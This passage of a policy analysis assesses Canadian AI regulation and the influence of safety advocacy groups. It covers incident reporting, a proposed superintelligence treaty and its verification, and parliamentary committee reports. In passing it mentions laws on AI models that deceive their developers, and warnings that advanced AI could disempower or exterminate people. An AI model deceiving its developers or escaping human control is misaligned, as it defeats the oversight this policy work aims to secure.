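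Canada should probably not copy the American definition of an incident word for word. The US state laws focus on deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify if it hurt nobody and involved no deception. The EU's code has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day reporting deadline, and Canada could do the same.

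A national law works best on companies that want to keep their paying customers in the country. If the Texas company ignored the law, Ottawa could stop buying from it and seek a court order against Canadian resellers, data centres and payment companies that dealt with it. That would threaten most of its Canadian revenue. These measures would do little about an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves, because the developer may have no Canadian revenue to lose and cannot recall the copies.

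### Would a treaty against superintelligence work?

A Canadian law could make companies more open about their models, but it could not stop a foreign laboratory from building superintelligence. ControlAI and several other groups want a treaty to prevent that. Any definition of superintelligence, whether by ability or by loss of control, would be hard to apply before someone had built the system, so in practice the treaty would mostly limit precursors. The easiest precursor to measure is probably the number of calculations used in training, but limiting that number might block harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

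The limit on calculations would also need constant revision. CSIS notes that more efficient methods could give small models the abilities of today's largest ones, so a fixed limit would gradually become too loose. The treaty would need a body that could lower the limit or, like the EU's regulator, designate a smaller model as dangerous.

Connor Leahy of ControlAI suggested to senators that AI should be regulated like the nuclear industry, where a company must prove that a reactor design is safe before building it. He said nobody yet knows how to prove that superintelligence is safe, so the rule would amount to a ban until scientists found a way. One advantage of this approach is that the developer bears the burden of proof, but governments would still have to decide which projects need approval.

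To verify compliance, inspectors would need records of what the chips in data centres were doing, not just satellite images of the buildings. They would also need a way to check those records without learning trade or military secrets. The EU can already demand access to a company's model because the company wants European customers, but inspectors would have no such leverage over a military laboratory.

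The treaty would also need the United States and China, and neither would be easy to bring in. Trump dismisses the danger, although his government has shown it will restrict a model for security reasons, and Congress is considering a power to block other models. Amodei wants democracies to agree on standards first and then coordinate with authoritarian governments. Earlier in 2026 he argued that those governments would keep going if democracies stopped. Heck's request for a safety law also included a ban on selling the best chips to China. Beijing might welcome limits that stopped the American lead from growing, or see them as an attempt to keep China behind permanently.

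Canada has led a treaty effort without the great powers before. In 1997 it hosted the signing of the ban on anti-personnel landmines, which more than 160 countries have joined, but not the United States, China or Russia. That treaty still did a lot of good because many other countries had made or used mines. But few countries other than the United States and China could build a frontier model, so a superintelligence treaty without those two would have little effect.

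A middle power can help prepare an international agreement. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that a policy adviser at a private event in Ottawa in June said "nothing would happen" if Mark Carney called for a pause on his own. The adviser wanted a coalition of middle powers instead. Bengio also told MPs to start with a few like-minded democracies, because an agreement among all 190 or so countries would take too long. Carney's proposed technology stability board could host such talks.

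The more immediate opportunity is in Europe. In September the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, offered to work with Canada, Britain and others on model evaluation, verification and early warning. Canada could contribute research on how to check what a data centre is doing. An agreement to exchange incident reports would also give all partners earlier notice of failures. To take part in that exchange, Canada would first need a law requiring companies to report incidents to it.

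## Has the advocacy changed Canadian policy?

Parliament now spends a lot of time on AI, but it has passed none of the laws the safety organisations asked for. In December 2026, several parties were interested in a proposal for a permanent House committee on AI (Legree, 2026, *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda*). It is harder to tell how much of this attention the organisations caused.

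### What the committees have reported

| Committee | Date of agreement to study AI | Report |
|---|---|---|
| House ethics (ETHI) | 17 September 2025 | Apparently none by early December 2026 |
| House industry (INDU) | 22 September 2025 | Expected in autumn 2026; apparently none by early December |
| House heritage | 22 September 2025 | April 2026 |
| Senate social affairs | 2 October 2025 | Interim report, 18 June 2026 |
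| Senate human rights | 5 February 2026 | Published after hearings ended in May 2026 |

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage held seven meetings in the autumn of 2025 and heard 43 witnesses on how AI affects the creative industries. Its report, *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on the Creative Industries* (2026), makes 13 recommendations. The committee recommends that the government require clear, standardised labels on everything generated entirely by AI, including on digital platforms, radio and television. It also recommends a framework for labelling work that people make with AI's help, using methods such as metadata or watermarks. *AI content should be labelled, heritage committee says* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the committee also wanted developers to get creators' permission before training AI on their copyrighted works.

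AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS) also wants labels, but the committee wanted them mainly to protect artists and public trust. The committee's eighth recommendation, that the government regulate "the harmful outcomes of AI, not the technology itself", conflicts with what the safety groups want. That approach suits penalties for a company whose product has hurt someone, but it would be an awkward basis for testing a model before release, let alone banning superintelligence. Only the Conservatives attached a separate opinion. Less than two months later, Martin Champoux, a vice-chair of the committee, signed ControlAI's statement on behalf of the Bloc's MPs.

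The committee asked for a formal response from the government, whose actions since April have matched some of the recommendations:

- **Labels.** Geist (2026), in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, argues that Bill C-34's labelling rule for social media does not fully deal with synthetic content that misleads people.
- **Advice on culture.** The committee wanted the government's AI advisory council to set up a working group on culture. In November, academics and a music publishers' chief executive joined a federal council for AI and culture, according to Legree.
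- **Copyright.** This was the subject of the committee's first recommendation, but the word does not appear once in the 50-page AI strategy of June 2026, according to Global News' *Canada’s AI strategy doesn’t mention copyright. Ottawa says ‘stay tuned’*.

The Senate social affairs committee came much closer to the safety groups' position. The Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology's *Fuelled by Technology, Powered by Humanity* (2026) asks the government to "urgently develop and implement a comprehensive legal framework regulating AI". The framework would include:

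- rigorous tests before deployment, based on a system's risk;
- an independent regulator to enforce the rules;
- the precautionary principle, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm;
- enough flexibility to respond quickly to new technology.

The Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology welcomed much of Bill C-34 but said it was not a comprehensive framework. The committee also recorded experts' warnings that AI approaching superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence. It did not recommend a ban or a treaty, and it left emergency planning and international governance for superintelligence to a later phase. The Senate gave the committee until 31 December 2026 to finish its study.

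The government published its AI strategy and introduced Bill C-34 shortly before the senators reported, so neither was a response to their recommendations. It has not introduced a general AI bill since.

The two committees disagree about when the law should apply. The Senate committee wants companies to test AI before anyone gets hurt, while the heritage committee wants rules aimed at harmful results. A minister who doesn't want a general AI law can therefore cite the heritage committee, an all-party committee of elected MPs.

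*Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a report by the Senate of Canada's human rights committee, finds the evidence on AI's overall effect on jobs inconclusive, but warns of fewer entry-level jobs for young people, more workplace surveillance and discrimination by algorithms. These findings are closer to the concerns of CUPE, Canada's largest union, than to ControlAI's warnings about extinction. CUPE told the committee that workers need strong laws to protect their jobs and rights, because AI will otherwise give employers sweeping new powers.

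ETHI heard from more of the superintelligence campaigners than any other committee did, so its apparent failure to report matters most to them. INDU held its last AI hearing on 16 June, and Giuliani wrote that a report would follow when the House returned in the autumn. The law professor Teresa Scassa suggested to INDU a national body to coordinate regulators and help federal and provincial rules work together. Ali Dehghantanha, a cybersecurity researcher, wanted companies to put a human-controlled checkpoint between an AI model and the application that uses it. The government has no recommendations from ETHI or INDU to answer until they report.

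### What the organisations asked for and what they got

In this table, "adopted" means the government has done what an organisation asked, whether or not the organisation's request was the reason. "In part" includes measures in bills that Parliament has not yet passed.

| Demand | Outcome | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| More Canadian computing capacity (AIGS) | Adopted | The 2026 strategy includes $700 million for affordable computing power and plans a public supercomputer |
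| A ministry of AI (AIGS) | Adopted in part | Mark Carney appointed an AI minister in May 2025, but the industry department still runs much of AI policy |
| Separate AI law from privacy reform and start again (OpenMedia and others) | Adopted in part | Bill C-36 reforms privacy law without an AI act attached, but no new AI act has followed |
| Labels on AI content (AIGS, Canadian SHIELD Institute) | Adopted in part | Bill C-34 would require some labels on social media |
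| Studies of how chatbots affect users before launch (Human Line Project) | Adopted in part | Bill C-34 would require protective measures and summaries of existing research, but no new studies |
| Canadian leadership of global AI talks (AIGS) | Adopted in part | Carney has proposed an international technology stability board, but not talks on a pause |
| Nationwide consultation on human-level AI (AIGS) | Adopted in part | The government has consulted on its strategy and on transparency, but not on whether anyone should build such AI |
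| A general AI law with an independent regulator (AIGS) | Recommended by a committee only | The Senate social affairs committee supports it |
| Tests or approval before release (Future of Life Institute, AIGS) | Recommended by a committee only | The same committee supports testing |
| A task force on human-level AI under the prime minister (AIGS) | Not taken up | No sign of one by AIGS's deadline of September 2026 |
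| A ban on superintelligence, in Canada and by treaty (ControlAI) | Not taken up | The government has not committed itself to either |
| An indefinite pause in advanced AI (Evitable) | Not taken up | The AI minister, Evan Solomon, avoided a direct answer when an MP asked about a pause |

AIGS did best when it asked for things the government or industry also wanted. AIGS favoured more computing capacity to make the country more resilient, while companies wanted that capacity to help them grow. The appointment of an AI minister is also an ambiguous success, because the minister, Solomon, has emphasised adoption more than regulation. Britain, France and the United Arab Emirates had already given ministers responsibility for AI, so Carney had other examples to follow.

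The government had also proposed labels in its 2023 amendments to AIDA, before AIGS's 2025 white paper. AIGS's support may have helped keep the idea under discussion, but it cannot take credit for putting the idea on the agenda.

Civil society may have had a small effect on how the government consults. About 160 people and groups had complained that the 30-day strategy consultation in 2025 was too short. The transparency consultation in 2026 ran for about two months, from late July to 22 September, and covered deepfakes, chatbots and AI agents, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency* (2026). OpenMedia contributed extensive recommendations. The government may have allowed more time because of the complaints, or because it was in less of a hurry.

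### Did ControlAI bring about the hearings?

ControlAI makes the boldest claim of influence. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, writes that the group's work "led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence" in Ottawa (Andrea, 2026). His post lists witnesses from ControlAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute. ControlAI repeats the claim on its website.

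The ETHI motion offers little evidence that the advocacy has changed Canadian policy. According to the transcript from the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (2025), members agreed to assess AI, "the challenges it poses, and how it should be regulated". The motion does not mention superintelligence.

Other committees took up AI at almost the same time. The motion for INDU's study came five days later (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, 2026). The heritage committee agreed to its study the same day, and the Senate authorised the social affairs study ten days after that. By 24 November the science and research committee was also holding hearings on AI (House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research, 2025). A small organisation with one Canadian staff member probably did not cause all of this. More likely,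 the committees acted because Parliament had just returned from its summer break, Canada had its first AI minister and the government was about to write a new strategy.

ControlAI also held most of its Canadian meetings after the ETHI motion. By its own count, it had briefed a combined total of about 50 lawmakers in Canada and Germany by around January 2026, four months after the motion, and that total passed 100 over the next two months.

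One meeting with the right MP could still have been enough to prompt the ETHI study. Luc Thériault, who proposed it, had been struck by a warning from leading AI scientists. The scientists therefore deserve some of the credit, but it is unclear who drew his attention to the warning.

The case that ControlAI influenced who testified is stronger. It could have suggested names to members, and most of the witnesses at four ETHI meetings wanted to stop or restrict superintelligence. ControlAI plausibly helped turn a general study of AI into one that included several hours on superintelligence. The evidence is circumstantial, though, because many of these witnesses ran organisations that could have approached the committee themselves.

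### Other explanations

Chatbot deaths and the Tumbler Ridge shooting explain Bill C-34's chatbot rules better than the superintelligence campaign. The Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology wrote that Tumbler Ridge had informed its discussions and renewed interest in AI legislation. The shooting probably also explains the bill's disclosure rule on contacting the police. Michael Geist called for that kind of disclosure after the attack, but news coverage had already made the problem obvious. The shooting was in February 2026, so it cannot explain why several committees decided to study AI the previous autumn.

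Scientists' warnings began well before any of these studies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both testified to the social affairs committee, whose report attributes the warnings about extinction to experts "including those who invented critical AI technologies". The scientists' influence is hard to separate from the campaigners', because both men have endorsed campaigns against superintelligence. Their reputations make lawmakers more willing to listen, and the campaigns give lawmakers something specific to support.

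John Menezes, head of Bell Canada's cybersecurity company, warned the same senators that people already considered some AI systems too powerful or unpredictable to release broadly. Lawmakers may find this warning more persuasive from a telecommunications executive than from an organisation that exists to campaign against superintelligence.

The leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, after the heritage and social affairs committees had reported and the government had introduced Bill C-34. Those calls may have contributed to the interest in a permanent AI committee that December, but they cannot explain the earlier decisions.

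Events abroad also mattered, mostly by providing examples. The social affairs committee listed laws in the European Union, Britain, Australia and California that Canada could learn from, and Australia's online safety regulator sent the committee a brief. Foreign laws make it easier for senators to recommend regulation, because senators can point to governments that have already tried it.

### What Canadians think

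Canadians are wary of AI. The Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology cited a 2025 survey of 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 34% of Canadians said they were willing to trust AI. A witness from UNICEF Canada told the committee that only 24% of Canadians had received any AI training, compared with 39% of people worldwide.

The government treats low trust mainly as a barrier to adoption. The senators also want more adoption, but they think a transparent regulatory system could help build trust.

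A poll question about trust in AI does not show how many people want a new law, or which law they want. Someone who distrusts AI might favour a ban on superintelligence or a regulator for chatbots, or might simply prefer not to use it. The responses to the government's 2025 consultation cannot be treated as a poll, because people chose whether to take part. Public concern may encourage politicians to act on AI, but they cannot tell from this evidence what to do about frontier models.

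### From access to a legal duty

Organisations can gain access to lawmakers, change what they discuss, win a recommendation from a committee or help create a legal duty. The evidence is strongest for access. AIGS testified to three committees in six weeks in early 2026: ETHI in January, the Senate social affairs committee in February and INDU in March. ControlAI's briefing count is self-reported, but official transcripts confirm that most of the main superintelligence groups testified.

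There is also good evidence that the discussion has changed. In April 2026 the whole Senate questioned Solomon about AI, although its report on the session, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is one sentence long and makes no recommendations. The social affairs committee has made superintelligence a priority for future study. The Progressives' *Need for Safe and Productive Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a senator's speech, warns of algorithms waging war in "conflicts we can’t even comprehend". But the change is uneven, since Giuliani found that INDU's study lacked focus on AI safety. Advocates probably contributed to the change, as some MPs based their questions on the groups' papers.

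AIGS has the clearest link to a recommendation. The social affairs committee's endnotes quote the group's founder, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, four times, including on the need for binding rules on tests before deployment. The committee also cites Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a University of California, Berkeley researcher who pointed out that aerospace, health care and finance already require such tests. On precaution, it relies on Bengio and Gideon Christian, who holds a research chair in AI and law at the University of Calgary. The organisation Gen(Z)AI proposed an independent regulator in a brief. AIGS was therefore one of several sources for the recommendation, and the committee might well have made it without the group.

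ControlAI is not on the committee's lists of witnesses and briefs, which run to 8 May 2026. It may have influenced the committee indirectly. Dawn Arnold, a committee member, had heard ControlAI's Connor Leahy testify elsewhere in April, and another member, Paulette Senior, has supported its campaign. But the committee could have learned about superintelligence from Hinton, Bengio or the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group that warned in its brief that AI could disempower people or drive them to extinction.

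No organisation can yet show that it helped create a new legal duty on AI companies. If Bill C-34 passes, child safety and digital rights groups will have a better claim than the superintelligence campaigners to have helped create its duties, because these groups were pressing for online safety law years before the bill. The Senate committee's recommendation on tests before deployment would still need a separate bill.
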